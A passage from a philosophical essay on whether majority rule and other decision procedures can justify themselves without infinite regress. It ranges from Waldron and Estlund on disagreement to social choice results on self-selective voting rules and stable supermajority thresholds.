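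Enoch also describes a more modest view, on which a majority decision may give people a reason to carry it out, and that reason may be so strong that their other reasons rarely outweigh it. This would explain how the opponent could have a duty to pay even though she prefers a two-thirds rule. She can think majority rule second-best and still give great weight to a decision in which all her fellow citizens took part. But she has to do the weighing herself, and in a rare case she may conclude that the tax is too unjust to pay. The minister's policy of acting on her own view of justice then survives as an exception. Most people would probably accept that, since few think a vote could oblige them to help with a massacre.

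Enoch also gives a reason not to rely on disagreement at all. Some purely factual claims are as controversial as any moral claim. For example, economists may disagree about whether the tax would drive investment abroad, but the government has to act on one view or the other. If governments could not act on disputed beliefs, they could do very little. Raz similarly argued that one can respect people as rational agents without giving up true beliefs that they dispute. The minister could say that she has listened to her opponents, given them her reasons, and then done what she believes is right.

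Raz's argument is good against the view that respect means deferring to other people's opinions, but less effective against the demand for a vote. The opponents of the tax can ask for a share in the decision without asking the minister to doubt her own view, and she can still argue that they are mistaken while they vote.

### When no vote would be legitimate

In *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron considers cases in which people dispute the conditions that make a vote legitimate. He concedes it is quite plausible that a majority of men has no moral right to decide for a whole community whether women may vote. By this standard, the 1959 referendum in which Swiss men rejected women's suffrage was illegitimate, and so was the 1971 referendum in which they approved it, because women could not vote in either. Supporters of women's suffrage would almost certainly have accepted the 1971 result, but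 on their own principles that vote was no more legitimate than the one they had lost.

Waldron denies that a court or a monarch would gain the right to decide if half the adults had no political rights, because the country's other institutions are likely to be tainted as well. He says that people in such a country are in a "legitimacy-free zone", where they can only hope that a legitimate democracy somehow emerges.

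Many disputes about democratic rights fall outside this zone. Suppose that everyone in a country can vote, including prisoners, and a majority votes to take the vote away from prisoners. People who think that a democracy must let prisoners vote can't object to how this decision was made, since prisoners took part. But they can object to every later vote, even one to give prisoners their rights back. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who cares about such rights, because by their own standard a vote could legitimately abolish the rights but not restore them.

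Waldron recommends that a society choosing between its present majoritarian procedure and an alternative use the present one as a practical matter, without claiming that this makes the result legitimate. Some people object that this privileges one of the options, and that if a society may privilege a procedure, it may as well privilege a view of justice. Waldron replies that the society is merely using the procedure, because it needs one and is stuck with this one for the time being.

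But he admits that his opponents can use the same defence. If a society could get away with choosing its constitution by a partisan test of which results are just, that might be a practical solution too. He insists only that nobody is required to choose this way. This concedes a lot to the minister, because where no procedure is legitimate, she can say that her decree is also a practical way of getting something decided. Waldron would then have to argue that it works badly or that people won't put up with it.

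Enoch objects that the justification for majority rule has changed completely, from each person's right to participate to convenience. The new justification also applies only to societies that already decide things by majority vote. In the United States, judges have overturned legislation for two centuries, so someone who wanted to use the familiar procedure for practical reasons would leave some questions to them. Waldron could answer that most disputes about courts and legislatures lie outside the legitimacy-free zone, where the right to participate still counts. That seems to be a correct reading of Waldron, but people also disagree about which rights are essential to democracy, so they will disagree about whether a dispute falls inside the zone.

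### Does disagreement favour majority rule?

Hobbes thought that people who fight over justice should accept any ruler who can stop the fighting. Waldron starts from the same kind of disagreement but concludes in favor of elected legislatures, so he needs an extra premise. Eisgruber identifies that premise as the idea that political procedures should show equal respect for persons, and distinguishes two ways of arguing from it to majority rule.

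One argument for majority rule relies on Waldron's answer to Beitz, that people disagree about which outcomes are respectful. Majority rule seems neutral between their views because it doesn't specify any result. Eisgruber calls this inference a non sequitur, because majority rule is itself one of the competing views about what equal respect requires. He adds that unrestricted majority rule has the "unattractive distinction of being rejected by almost everybody".

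Suppose three citizens all accept majority rule as part of a larger arrangement. One wants it with a court to protect free speech, another with a court to protect property, and the third with guaranteed seats for minorities. If the society adopts majority rule and leaves out everything they disagree about, it has chosen a system that none of them wanted. So their disagreement about the details is no reason to keep only the part they agree on.

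Eisgruber also rejects the legitimacy-free zone, which he thinks Waldron retreats to after seeing that majority rule isn't neutral. Even if no answer is neutral, one may still be the best. People have to defend their views about procedures on the merits, knowing that others will dispute them. On this view, the minister is right that everybody acts on some disputed view, but it doesn't follow that all disputed views are equally good.

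The other way to defend majority rule is as a controversial moral position. On this view, people are entitled to govern themselves by their own judgments, including their judgments about justice. Eisgruber finds the idea powerful. A people that could decide only minor matters, while someone else settled questions of justice, would not be governing itself in the way that matters most. If that is right, the minister wrongs her fellow citizens by imposing the tax, even if the tax is just.

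A proceduralist who argues in this way can answer the charge of arbitrariness while admitting that she is not neutral, since she imposes majority rule on people who would prefer two-thirds. Those people keep their votes and can use them to repeal the tax or change the rule, whereas the minister's decree gives them no part in the decision. This difference seems to justify treating the two cases differently, though it will mean less to a minority that expects to lose every vote. It doesn't help her choose between a bare majority and two-thirds, because both rules give everyone a vote.

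It also doesn't follow that the legislature should have the last word. Eisgruber points out that there were more than 260 million Americans and only 535 members of Congress, and that most citizens have no hope of joining them. Aristotle considered elections aristocratic for this reason, and thought that a true democracy would fill offices by lot. The usual answer is that voters can remove legislators who ignore them. Eisgruber replies that "voter" is a political office with its own incentives. Voters choose from a short list of candidates, in secret and without giving reasons, and each can be almost certain that her ballot will make no difference. They therefore have little reason to study the issues, and nothing discourages them from voting in their own interest. The same people are expected to behave quite differently on a jury. Other institutions might therefore sometimes represent the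 people's judgments about justice better than legislatures do.

Part of this argument could support the opposite conclusion, because a rich voter whose ballot almost certainly won't affect her taxes loses almost nothing by voting for the tax she thinks just. The surveys on redistricting also found that people consider more than their own party's advantage. Eisgruber's objection is more convincing as a warning that the principle of self-government doesn't settle which institutions to use. Two people can agree that citizens should decide questions of justice and still disagree about whether Congress, a court or a citizens' assembly represents them.

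### Politics all the way down

Mac Amhlaigh argued that disagreement about everything leaves no basis for preferring legislatures to courts. Bellamy, relying on Bernard Williams, answered that politics goes all the way down. Adrienne Stone also responded, and Mac Amhlaigh replied to both in a short rejoinder, *Clinging to my turtle* (2016).

Four years later, Mac Amhlaigh (2020), in *Friend or Foe?*, examined whether Williams really supports Bellamy's position. In a late essay, Williams had criticised what he called political moralism, which works out moral principles first and then applies them to politics. Some moralists use politics to put their principles into effect, as a utilitarian does when she wants the government to maximise welfare. Others, including many liberals, use morality to set a framework within which politics may take place. Williams thought both should start instead with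 the "first political question" of how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. It comes first because it is the most important, and a society has to keep answering it.

Order is necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient, since a gang can also keep order. Williams therefore added the "basic legitimation demand", that a state must offer a justification of its power to each person under it. When one group merely terrorises another, he thought, the situation isn't political, because politics is supposed to end such terror. He regarded the demand as a moral requirement that belongs to politics itself, unlike principles that philosophers bring to it from outside. A state can meet the demand without being liberal, and what counts as an acceptable justification depends on historical circumstances.

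Bellamy wanted a standard for judging procedures that didn't depend on a disputed theory of justice, and Williams seemed to provide one. On Bellamy's reading, people can find power acceptable because of how a government uses it, even when they disagree about its purposes. He had argued in an earlier book that a society must start somewhere, either with its existing institutions or with whatever it can put together, and then leave those institutions open to challenge while using them. He thought legislatures were best suited to this, and described legislative decision-making as a neutral way to resolve disagreements about procedure.

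Mac Amhlaigh's strongest objection is to the word "neutral". People may disagree about which policies are good, what rights they have, and whether a legislature is the fairest body to settle such disagreements. Anyone who lets the legislature settle that last question has already taken a side on it. Mac Amhlaigh concludes that Waldron and Bellamy are moralists in Williams's sense. Waldron makes legislative supremacy the framework for legitimate politics, and Bellamy makes it the goal a society should work towards. Williams would have accepted that a country with powerful courts could also satisfy the demand.

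Bellamy might reply that a government fails the demand if it leaves some group "radically disadvantaged", and that people without an equal say are in that position. But Williams was thinking of coercion, torture, humiliation and death. As Mac Amhlaigh says, it is a stretch to put a constitutional court's decision to strike down a statute in the same category.

Mac Amhlaigh is less fair to Waldron. He reads Waldron as claiming that fairness, voice and participation settle the choice in favour of legislatures, even though people disagree about procedures. In the passage he cites, Waldron says only that people have no choice but to consider these reasons, and he argues for legislatures separately. Waldron also reserved the legitimacy-free zone for extreme cases, whereas Mac Amhlaigh treats it as Waldron's general answer to disputes about procedure. The objection to neutrality still holds, because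 Waldron's separate argument also depends on a view of political equality that people can reject.

It is also doubtful that losers will accept only a legislature's decisions. Bellamy thinks a procedure should help people feel they ought to accept decisions they dispute. Hickey (2024), in *Beware these Dworkinian Wolves (in 'Neo-Elyian' Clothing)*, shares this concern with legitimacy, and complains that constitutional theorists since Rawls have judged institutions too much by the justice of their results. But he thinks that, over time, citizens may also come to accept judges' decisions they consider wrong, provided the judges rely on reasons that go beyond the result in the case before them. If so, a concern with acceptance doesn't by itself favour legislatures.

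Williams's demand also gives proceduralists less help against the minister than they might hope. The minister keeps order, terrorises nobody and can explain to every taxpayer why she thinks the tax is just. People used to elections would probably find that explanation unacceptable, but people in a country that had never held one might accept it.

Mac Amhlaigh offers what he calls a partial defence of legislative supremacy. He argues for a presumption in favour of a government's existing procedures, even for settling disputes about those procedures, if the system as a whole provides security and welfare in a reasonably just and fair way and respects certain basic moral limits. He follows the philosopher David Copp in comparing such a government to a leaky boat, which is better than no boat when one is at sea. The passengers may still mutiny if the captain is incompetent or unjust. Otherwise,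 anyone who wants to replace the procedures must show that the new ones would be fairer and that the change would be worth its moral costs. Mac Amhlaigh thinks this will be difficult, if not impossible, as long as people disagree in good faith about which procedures are fairer.

This defence depends on fewer disputed claims than Bellamy's, but still on some. A citizen may deny that her government is reasonably just, or ask why reformers should bear the burden of proof when nobody ever had to justify the existing rules to her. The defence also favours existing procedures, whatever they are. It would give Britain good reason to leave the last word with Parliament, and the United States equally good reason to leave it with the Supreme Court. In the dispute over the tax, each legislature would keep its current voting rule, so the same 54 votes would be enough to pass the tax under a bare-majority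 rule but not under a two-thirds rule, and Mac Amhlaigh's defence would support both results.

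## Can a shared principle or a settled practice stop the regress?

Mac Amhlaigh's presumption favours whatever procedure a country already has, so it can't show which of the two legislatures in the tax example has the better voting rule. Many proceduralists want a stopping point for the regress that distinguishes better procedures from worse ones and doesn't need another procedure to justify it. Some look for a principle that nobody can reasonably reject. Others think it is enough that officials follow a settled practice, or that the losers can change the rules later.

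### Whose objections count?

Estlund (2011) holds in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* that the state may coerce people only on grounds that no "qualified" point of view could reject. He prefers "qualified" to "reasonable" because he finds the everyday sense of "reasonable" too broad. Not long ago, people who were reasonable in that sense disagreed about whether women were men's equals, and he doesn't see why the views of those who denied it should have blocked a law that assumed equality. On his account, anyone who denies the equality of the sexes or the races is therefore disqualified, even if they haven't been outvoted.

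Estlund accepts that the principle applies to itself. If a qualified person could reject it, nobody could use it to justify a law. He avoids this by holding that anyone who rejects the principle is disqualified. The philosopher David Copp, who does reject it, complained that this was merely a device to save the theory. Estlund replies with the example of Mary, who thinks that people who are mistaken about anything have no claim to a justification they could accept. Her other views are acceptable, but it seems right to disqualify her for her view about whose objections count. Estlund infers that a qualified person must hold the correct view on that subject, which he takes to be his principle.

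But Mary dismisses everyone who disagrees with her, while Copp could respect most people's objections and reject only Estlund's account of how much they count. Showing that Mary is disqualified therefore falls well short of showing that Copp is. Estlund admits that his argument isn't conclusive and calls the principle a "provisional leap", a premise worth adopting to see how good a theory one can build on it. Darwin similarly relied on inheritance without good evidence of how it worked. This is a sensible way to develop a theory, but a premise that philosophers are still trying out can hardly oblige a citizen to pay a tax.

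Estlund's epistemic proceduralism also relies on the claim that democratic procedures reach good decisions more often than a coin toss would. Waldron doubted that anyone could know this while people disagree about which decisions are good. Estlund answers that scientists are in the same position. They can't compare a method's results with the truth directly, so they argue that the method is likely to lead to the truth, whatever it is. Similarly, whatever justice requires of the rich, people with different incomes and information may be more likely to discover it by debating than by tossing a coin. But scientists can often test a method on questions whose answers they now agree on. Defenders of democracy have fewer such questions, and voters have got some of them wrong, as when the Swiss rejected women's suffrage in 1959.

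If good decisions matter, there seems to be a case for giving more votes to the people most likely to make them, as John Stuart Mill proposed for the educated. In a town with 30 graduates and 70 other voters, giving each graduate three votes would give the graduates 90 votes out of 160, enough to win without anyone else's support. Estlund objects that even a sample of graduates corrected for race, gender and religion may share harmful biases that nobody has identified. He says that nobody has shown this worry to be unreasonable and that it therefore blocks Mill's scheme, though he doesn't claim that everyone should share the worry.

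Several critics reply that doubts about democracy are no more speculative than this worry about graduates. One doubt is that voters have little incentive to study the issues, and Estlund himself thinks armchair arguments about their competence are inconclusive either way. If that unproven worry is enough to block Mill's scheme, a similar worry about ordinary voters seems enough to block the claim that they do better than chance. Estlund's usual defence is that equal votes are the default because unequal votes rank some citizens above others. That is a good reason to prefer equal votes to Mill's scheme, but not to prefer them to a coin toss, which doesn't rank anyone either.

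A proceduralist who accepts all of this would still face the dispute about the tax, because a person who wants a two-thirds majority doesn't deny anyone's equality, and either threshold might do better than a coin flip. The proceduralist would also have given up some of Waldron's generosity towards people who disagree, by putting certain moral claims beyond the vote. A social democrat may then ask to add fair taxation to those claims. Estlund offers no general account of what separates qualified views from unqualified ones, so it is hard to say why that request should be refused.

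### Equality that everyone can see

Christiano (2011) offers a principle with clearer limits in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*. He thinks a just society advances its members' interests equally. But people disagree about what this requires, and a government that got it right could still seem contemptuous to some of the people it treated justly. Christiano concludes that a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see, which he calls public equality. A rich citizen may not see how a tax on her fortune treats her as an equal, but she can see that her vote counts as much as anyone else's.

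In Christiano's view, public equality also requires freedom of conscience, association and expression, as well as privacy and a minimum of economic resources. Public equality is the source of both the vote's authority and these limits on it. When a legislature knowingly passes a law that clearly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights, it undermines the equality that gave its decisions authority, and that law has no democratic authority. Christiano compares such a law to a sadist's pleasure, which may have no value even though pleasure may normally be good in itself.

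The political theorist Corey Brettschneider (2011), in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, thinks that such a law keeps some authority, but that weightier considerations override it. Similarly, if you promise to meet a friend for coffee but stop to help the victim of an accident, you act rightly but still owe your friend something, perhaps an apology. Christiano replies with the example of a legislature that forbids one innocent citizen to vote in an election or two. A court could surely overturn this law, but if every democratic decision had some weight, it is hard to see how the loss of one or two ballots could outweigh it. This is a good example against simple weighing, though Brettschneider could say that the insult to the citizen matters far more than the ballots. Both agree that a vote can't make the exclusion legitimate.

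Somebody still has to decide which laws violate public equality. Christiano would let courts decide if they reliably struck down those laws and no others, but he isn't sure that American courts do. People who disagree about which laws violate public equality will also disagree about which courts are reliable.

A critic may again ask for more, since if poverty can prevent people from living as equals, perhaps fortunes large enough to buy newspapers and finance campaigns can too. Christiano would answer that public equality can't extend much further than his short list, because further demands would be too controversial for everyone to see them as equal treatment. But the items on the list are also controversial once someone has to apply them. Nearly everyone may agree that a society mustn't let a citizen starve but disagree about whether the economic minimum includes a university education.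 Brettschneider thinks the ideal of public equality is itself controversial, because on his reading it includes an interest in being "at home" in the world, and he worries that courts would use it to impose disputed moral views. Christiano replies that advanced liberal democracies already show a kind of agreement on it. If so, the principle gets some of its support from what people in certain countries happen to accept.

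Respecting people's votes also differs from obeying them. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* grants that respect for people's capacity to judge may require free speech and an equal vote, but denies that it requires treating their votes as reasons to act. Losers can't obey out of respect for the correctness of the majority's judgment, since they think it is mistaken. They also can't easily appeal to the value of controlling one's own life as a reason to obey. In a country with a million voters, each voter gains about a millionth of the control over a rule that binds everyone, but gives up much of her control over how that rule affects her.

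Christiano might say that a person who disobeys puts her own judgment above everyone else's. Viehoff's answer is that when she refuses to comply with an unjust law, her reason is that the law is unjust, and her belief that it is unjust isn't a further reason. If she is wrong, she never had the reason she thought she had, so she hasn't claimed any special status for her own opinions. This seems right about someone who quietly refuses to comply, but it is a weaker defense of the finance minister who orders the tax, because she also makes other people act on her view.

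### Majority rule as a way to choose rules

A more modest principle might attract wider agreement. People object to majority rule in particular cases, but perhaps they can all accept it as a way to choose among procedures. Matthew Verdin suggests this in an undergraduate thesis, *Defending the Majoritarian Case Against Judicial Review* (2012), in response to Dworkin's example of the overcrowded lifeboat. Waldron would let the passengers vote on a general rule but not on whom to throw overboard. From this, Verdin infers that reasonable people dispute only where to apply majority rule.

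The lifeboat example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose the boat holds five people in their twenties and a man of seventy. Everyone knows that a rule requiring the oldest to go would pick him, so a five-to-one vote for that rule differs little from a vote to drown him. He could reasonably insist on drawing straws, whatever the majority preferred.

Disputes about constitutions are even less favourable to Verdin's suggestion. British Columbia's legislature required 60 percent for a new electoral system because it didn't accept that a bare majority should be enough to choose one. The political theorist Stephen Macedo defends supermajority rules because any of us might end up in a minority. Verdin answers that such rules express distrust of fellow citizens and give the minority less reason to talk to the majority, since the minority can block a proposal without persuading anyone.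 This may be a good argument for simple majorities, but it doesn't make Macedo's view unreasonable.

Verdin admits that his defence needs some moral content. He assumes that everyone has rights, and argues that people fit to have rights are fit to help decide what those rights are. This is a good argument against an absolute monarch, but it is less useful against Macedo, who can accept it and still want a higher threshold.

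### What officials accept

Legal philosophers face a similar regress when they ask what makes a law valid. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that the chain of legal authority ends in a practice. Suppose someone challenges a county council's by-law. The council can cite a minister's order that gave it the power to make by-laws, and the minister can cite an Act of Parliament. If the challenger asks why Acts of Parliament are law, the minister has no higher enactment to cite. Judges and other officials simply treat them as law, and criticise colleagues who don't. Hart used the term "rule of recognition" for the rule that officials follow in identifying law.

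H. L. A. Hart thought it made no sense to call the rule of recognition valid or invalid. A law is valid if it passes the tests in that rule, so asking whether the rule itself is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris was really a metre long. We can find out what the rule is by watching how officials behave. Someone may reasonably object to the rule, but her objection doesn't show that officials follow a different one.

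Hart's rule of recognition stops the regress of legal validity, and the proceduralist can accept it without giving up any part of her view. But it doesn't give her the reason to obey that she was looking for. On Hart's account, officials may accept the rule out of habit, respect for tradition or self-interest, and most citizens need only comply. Officials in apartheid South Africa had a rule of recognition too. Hart wanted people to be able to say that something was the law and that it was too wicked to obey.

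Settled practice can also leave a dispute about procedure unresolved. Virginia's justices agreed that the state constitution was law but divided four to three over the meaning of "general election" in it. Hart allowed that when courts answer a new question about fundamental rules, their authority to answer it may depend on whether people accept the answer afterwards. That explains how such a ruling can become settled law, but it doesn't give the voters who approved the amendment a reason to regard the ruling as legitimate.

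Estlund denies that actual consent is enough, even if it comes from the whole population and not only from officials. People's views change, and he sees no good reason to hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification she accepted in college. A policy meant to last for decades needs a justification that would survive reasonable changes of mind.

### The need for some common rule

If people need a common procedure badly enough, the fact that they already have one may be a reason to use it. Waldron relied on this when he recommended whatever procedure a society is "stuck with". The political theorist Richard North (2003), in *A Response to Jeremy Waldron's Law and Disagreement*, objects that Waldron can't derive the primacy of democracy from intractable disagreement. If a procedure's only merit is that it is already in place, an aristocracy has as good a reason to keep its procedure as a democracy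 does. Waldron can object that aristocrats deny other people a voice, but then he is relying on the moral value of having one, which people can dispute.

In the earlier example, two regions disagreed about a tax on fortunes but both wanted a common policy. Suppose the northern region passes the tax first and makes it hard to repeal. The southern region now gets a payoff of 1 if it adopts the tax and 0 if it refuses, so it adopts the tax, and the northern region gets the result it values at 2. If the southern region had acted first, it would have got its own way. The need for a common policy therefore benefits whichever region can commit itself first, even though each needs the other's cooperation equally.

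A government in power is usually in the stronger position. Suppose a general rules a country in which almost everyone would prefer elections, but anyone who disobeys alone will go to prison. Each citizen has a reason to obey as long as the others do, and their obedience keeps the general in power. Even if he provides order they need, that doesn't show he has a right to rule. Viehoff describes a democrat in Hobbes's tradition who believes that only elections treat people with equal respect, yet thinks that dictatorships have as much authority as democracies if they coordinate people equally well.

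Viehoff tries to avoid this result by looking at relationships between equals, such as friendships and marriages. Suppose a couple disagree about where to live, and one of them has far more money and could leave more easily. If they are to live as equals, that advantage shouldn't decide the matter, so they need a procedure that their unequal power hasn't shaped. Viehoff thinks something similar is true of citizens, and that by obeying the result of an equal vote they avoid acting on their advantages over one another.

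This gives a proceduralist a reason to reject both the general's rule and the northern region's tactics. But it is another principle, and people can reasonably doubt that millions of strangers should relate to one another as friends do. It also doesn't single out voting, because drawing lots would keep unequal power out of the decision too. Viehoff recognises that his argument may support lotteries.

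### Rules that the losers can change

A proceduralist could admit that her country's rules came from power or accident and ask people to accept them for now, provided that the losers can use those rules to seek a change. Opponents of the tax who want a two-thirds rule could try to elect legislators who would repeal the tax or raise the threshold, whereas the minister's decree gives the losers no such recourse. Like Zurn's account of legitimacy by degrees, this reply rejects Completion, the premise that a procedure has no legitimacy unless the series above it ends.

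How much the possibility of revising the rules offers a minority depends on its chances of changing them. From 1921 to 1972, unionists won every general election to Northern Ireland's parliament. Nationalists could vote, stand for election and argue their case, but they never had a turn in government. In 1929 the parliament replaced the proportional system used in its first two elections with plurality voting for nearly all its seats. The rules could be changed lawfully, but in practice only unionists could change them. A permanent minority could reasonably say that the mere possibility of revision was not enough.

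Entrenched rules, which ordinary majorities can't change, cause a different problem. Suppose 55 percent of voters adopt the two-thirds rule, which also applies to any legislative vote to repeal it. In a legislature of 100, 34 members can then keep the rule against the wishes of the other 66. The United States Constitution goes further in one respect, because no state can lose its equal representation in the Senate without its own consent. California has two senators for about 39 million people, and Wyoming has two for fewer than 600,000. Californians who think this unfair can campaign against it, but they have little chance of changing it through the Constitution's own procedures.

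Revisability can justify entrenching some rules. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would abolish its basic democratic principles. One can defend this ban as a way to keep revision possible, since a vote to end elections would take away everyone's peaceful means of changing anything else. But the Basic Law also forbids amendments that would abolish the country's division into states. A Germany without states could still hold elections, and its voters could later bring the states back, so protecting the states needs some other justification.

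Waldron is suspicious of attempts to put disputed rights beyond a vote. If people disagree in good faith about a right and the constitution nevertheless protects it, the community has already taken a side. One can then ask how it did so, if not through an earlier procedure in which the right was "up for grabs". In the German case, the answer leads back to state parliaments acting under military occupation. Origins therefore still matter wherever revision is impossible, even though the appeal to revision was meant to make them less important.

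### Can a majority vote to end majority rule?

In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote was not free, because the government had arrested Communist members or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers were there to intimidate the rest. But we can imagine a fair referendum in which 54 percent of voters choose a dictator for life.

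The political scientist Herbert McClosky argued in 1949 that a majority can't logically use the power it gets from the majority principle to abolish that principle, because a principle "prohibits its own negation" (quoted in Charles 2013, *The Proceduralist Case for Judicial Review*). But using a power to end that same power is not always contradictory. An owner's rights over her house include the power to sell it, and the sale ends those rights. Perhaps a majority can give up its power in the same way.

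A better objection concerns later voters. Suppose that after four years 70 percent of the country wants elections again. If the original 54 percent had authority because everyone had an equal say, the later voters are entitled to an equal say too. Verdin therefore thinks that a majority may adopt only procedures that a future majority can change. On this view, the vote for the dictator gives him no right to stay in power once most people want him gone.

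Hart distinguished a parliament that can make any law except one that binds its successors from a parliament that can also permanently limit its own power. He thought both were logically possible, and that the practice of officials determined which one a country had. That practice can determine what a majority may lawfully give up, but an equal say for later voters is a moral reason to prefer the parliament that can't bind them. People who value lasting commitments, such as a permanent guarantee to a minority, could reasonably disagree.

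Charles would allow a majority to give up more power than Verdin would. He compares electing a dictator with giving a court final authority over constitutional rights, a majority decision that may be almost as hard to reverse. He says that proceduralists such as Waldron expect either both decisions to be acceptable or neither. Charles distinguishes them by asking whether something other than a majority vote could properly decide the questions involved, and whether the new procedure is fair and suited to them. The dictator fails on every count, but Charles argues that an ideal constitutional court passes because it is neutral between the parties, deliberates openly and gives principled reasons.

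These conditions depend on a view about which procedures are fair, even if, as he claims, they don't depend on any view about which results are just. Waldron would deny that it is fair for nine judges to overrule a legislature. Charles and Verdin would also disagree about existing courts. An amendment to overturn a constitutional ruling of the U.S. Supreme Court needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so 13 states can block a change that the other 37 want. Verdin objects to judicial review when a majority can't reverse the judges, while Charles could accept this if the court was fair enough. A majority vote wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about what a majority vote can legitimately give away.

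## Can a group vote on how to vote?

The disagreement between Charles and Verdin about what a majority may give away has a counterpart in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a single decision. Researchers in this field ask what happens when a group uses a voting rule to choose its voting rule, and whether doing so can ever end the regress.

### Getting everyone to agree

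The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock faced the regress in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), their study of how people might choose a constitution. *Social Mechanism Design* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) quotes their proposed solution: "To avoid this, we turn to the unanimity rule."

If all hundred legislators agree on a threshold for tax laws, nobody can ask why other people's view of procedures should bind her. Buchanan and Tullock didn't want unanimity for everyday laws. They thought a person choosing a constitution would weigh the harm others could do by outvoting her against the time and effort of getting more people to agree. Everyone might then consent to majority rule for many ordinary decisions.

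But unanimity is hard to get. If each of the hundred members independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposed rule, all of them will accept it only about 37 percent of the time. Unless everyone accepts the new rule, the old one stays in force, so anyone who gains from it can veto the change, as every American state could under the Articles of Confederation.

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) shows that such a veto can protect even rule by three people. Suppose the three decide everything by majority vote among themselves, and changing this system takes the agreement of every citizen. Gafni proved that the system will survive whatever the citizens expect to vote on, as long as people who are indifferent to a change vote against it. In a country of a hundred citizens, it would survive even if the other 97 all wanted elections.

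People can also object to a unanimity requirement, and Abramowitz and Mattei point out that everyone in a group might object to it. If all hundred legislators think 60 votes should be enough to change the voting rule, someone who insists on unanimity has to accept their unanimous view that it is unnecessary. More often, members will disagree about whether to require unanimity, and its defenders will need an argument that doesn't depend on everyone's agreement.

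### The same ballots one level up

The 100 voters in the earlier example elect A by plurality, B in a runoff and C by pairwise comparison. Suppose they vote on which of these three rules to use, and each voter cares only about who will win. Her ranking of the rules then follows from her ranking of the candidates.

| Voters | Ranking of candidates | Ranking of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, C, B | Plurality, pairwise, runoff |
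| 35 | B, C, A | Runoff, pairwise, plurality |
| 25 | C, B, A | Pairwise, runoff, plurality |

If they choose the rule by plurality, plurality wins with 40 first choices. If they use a runoff, pairwise comparison is eliminated and the runoff beats plurality by 60 to 40. If they compare the rules in pairs, pairwise comparison wins, beating plurality by 60 to 40 and the runoff by 65 to 35. If they then voted on how to choose the rule for choosing the rule, they would get the same three answers. Adding the Borda count doesn't help, because it elects C, as pairwise comparison does. Voters are therefore indifferent between the two, and C's supporters still face the same opponents.

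Each voter ranks the rules in the same order as the corresponding candidates. None of these rules depends on the names of the options, so each gives the same result as before, with only the names changed. Voting at a higher level could help if people judged procedures differently from candidates, but these voters disagree about both in the same way.

The result also depends on which rules are on the ballot. If pairwise comparison is left off, the runoff beats plurality by 60 to 40 in a plurality vote, because C's supporters prefer B to A. Whoever draws up the ballot can therefore decide whether the group keeps plurality, and the voters have had no say in which rules are listed.

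### Rules that choose themselves

Perhaps a good voting rule would select itself whatever the rival rules were. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, made this idea into a precise test. A rule is self-selective if it picks itself when a group uses it to choose among voting rules. It is universally self-selective if it does this for every possible set of ballots and against every finite set of rivals, allowing for ties.

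Koray applied the test to rules that meet two modest requirements. A candidate whom everybody ranks first must always win (unanimity), and the rule must treat all candidates alike (neutrality). He proved that such a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter always gets her favourite.

A dictatorship passes because the dictator already gets the candidate she likes best, so no other rule can give her a better result, and hers is the only vote that counts. Pairwise comparison did well with the 100 ballots above, but it fails with others. Suppose 34 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, another 33 rank them B, C, A, and the last 33 rank them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so pairwise comparison needs a way to break the cycle. If it uses the Borda count, A wins with 101 points to B's 100 and C's 99. Now suppose the only alternative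 rule is dictatorship by one of C's supporters, which would elect C. Since 66 voters prefer C to A, a group using pairwise comparison would vote 66 to 34 for the dictatorship.

The theorem is closely related to Kenneth Arrow's result about voting. Plurality won among the 100 voters only when pairwise comparison was also an option, so its choice between two options depended on a third. A universally self-selective rule can't have this dependence. Arrow had already proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can avoid it for all possible ballots, respect unanimous preferences and produce a consistent ranking.

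None of this shows that a dictator has a better right than anyone else to choose a procedure. The voters in Koray's test judge a rule only by the winner it produces. Most democrats would presumably refuse to live under a dictator, even one who shared their taste in candidates, and the test leaves out this kind of preference.

Another objection is that the menu includes rules that hardly anyone would defend. In *Self-selective social choice functions* (2008), Koray and Arkadii Slinko use a constitution to remove inefficient rules before comparing the rest. A rule can pass the test more easily when it has fewer rivals. But the group must then already have a constitution, and somebody must have decided which rules it would exclude.

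### Thresholds that survive their own vote

Koray's theorem doesn't cover the dispute over the wealth tax, because a two-thirds requirement isn't neutral. It favours leaving the law as it is. The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied requirements of this sort in 2004. They call a threshold self-stable if no other threshold can get enough votes under the existing one to replace it. People want different thresholds because they have different expectations. Someone who expects to oppose most proposals will want them to be hard to pass.

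Suppose 55 of the hundred legislators want a threshold of 67 votes and 45 want 51. Under the 51-vote rule, the 55 have enough votes to adopt the 67-vote rule. The 45 would then like to go back, but they are 22 votes short of the new threshold, so the 67-vote rule stays in place.

The higher threshold would survive with only 34 supporters. The 51-vote rule needs 50 supporters to block a rival rule, and a unanimity rule needs only one. So the survival of a high threshold is weak evidence that people approve of it.

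Barberà and Jackson also considered constitutions with one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. If the legislature needs 51 votes to pass a law but 67 to alter that requirement, the 55 who want a higher threshold can't get it. The same hundred people, with the same opinions, can have either of two stable constitutions, depending on where they started.

Gafni doubts that the second threshold gives much protection in practice. Whoever controls ordinary decisions also controls budgets, appointments and emergency measures, and may be able to use them to make the higher rule ineffective.

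### Is a stable rule a fair one?

Stability seems to favour democracy in one case. Suppose everyone expects to support half of all future proposals and oppose the other half, independently of everyone else. Simple majority then gives each person a better chance of getting her way than any higher threshold does. With three voters, for example, the chance is three-quarters under majority rule and five-eighths if a proposal needs all three votes. Everyone would vote to replace the higher threshold, so only simple majority would last.

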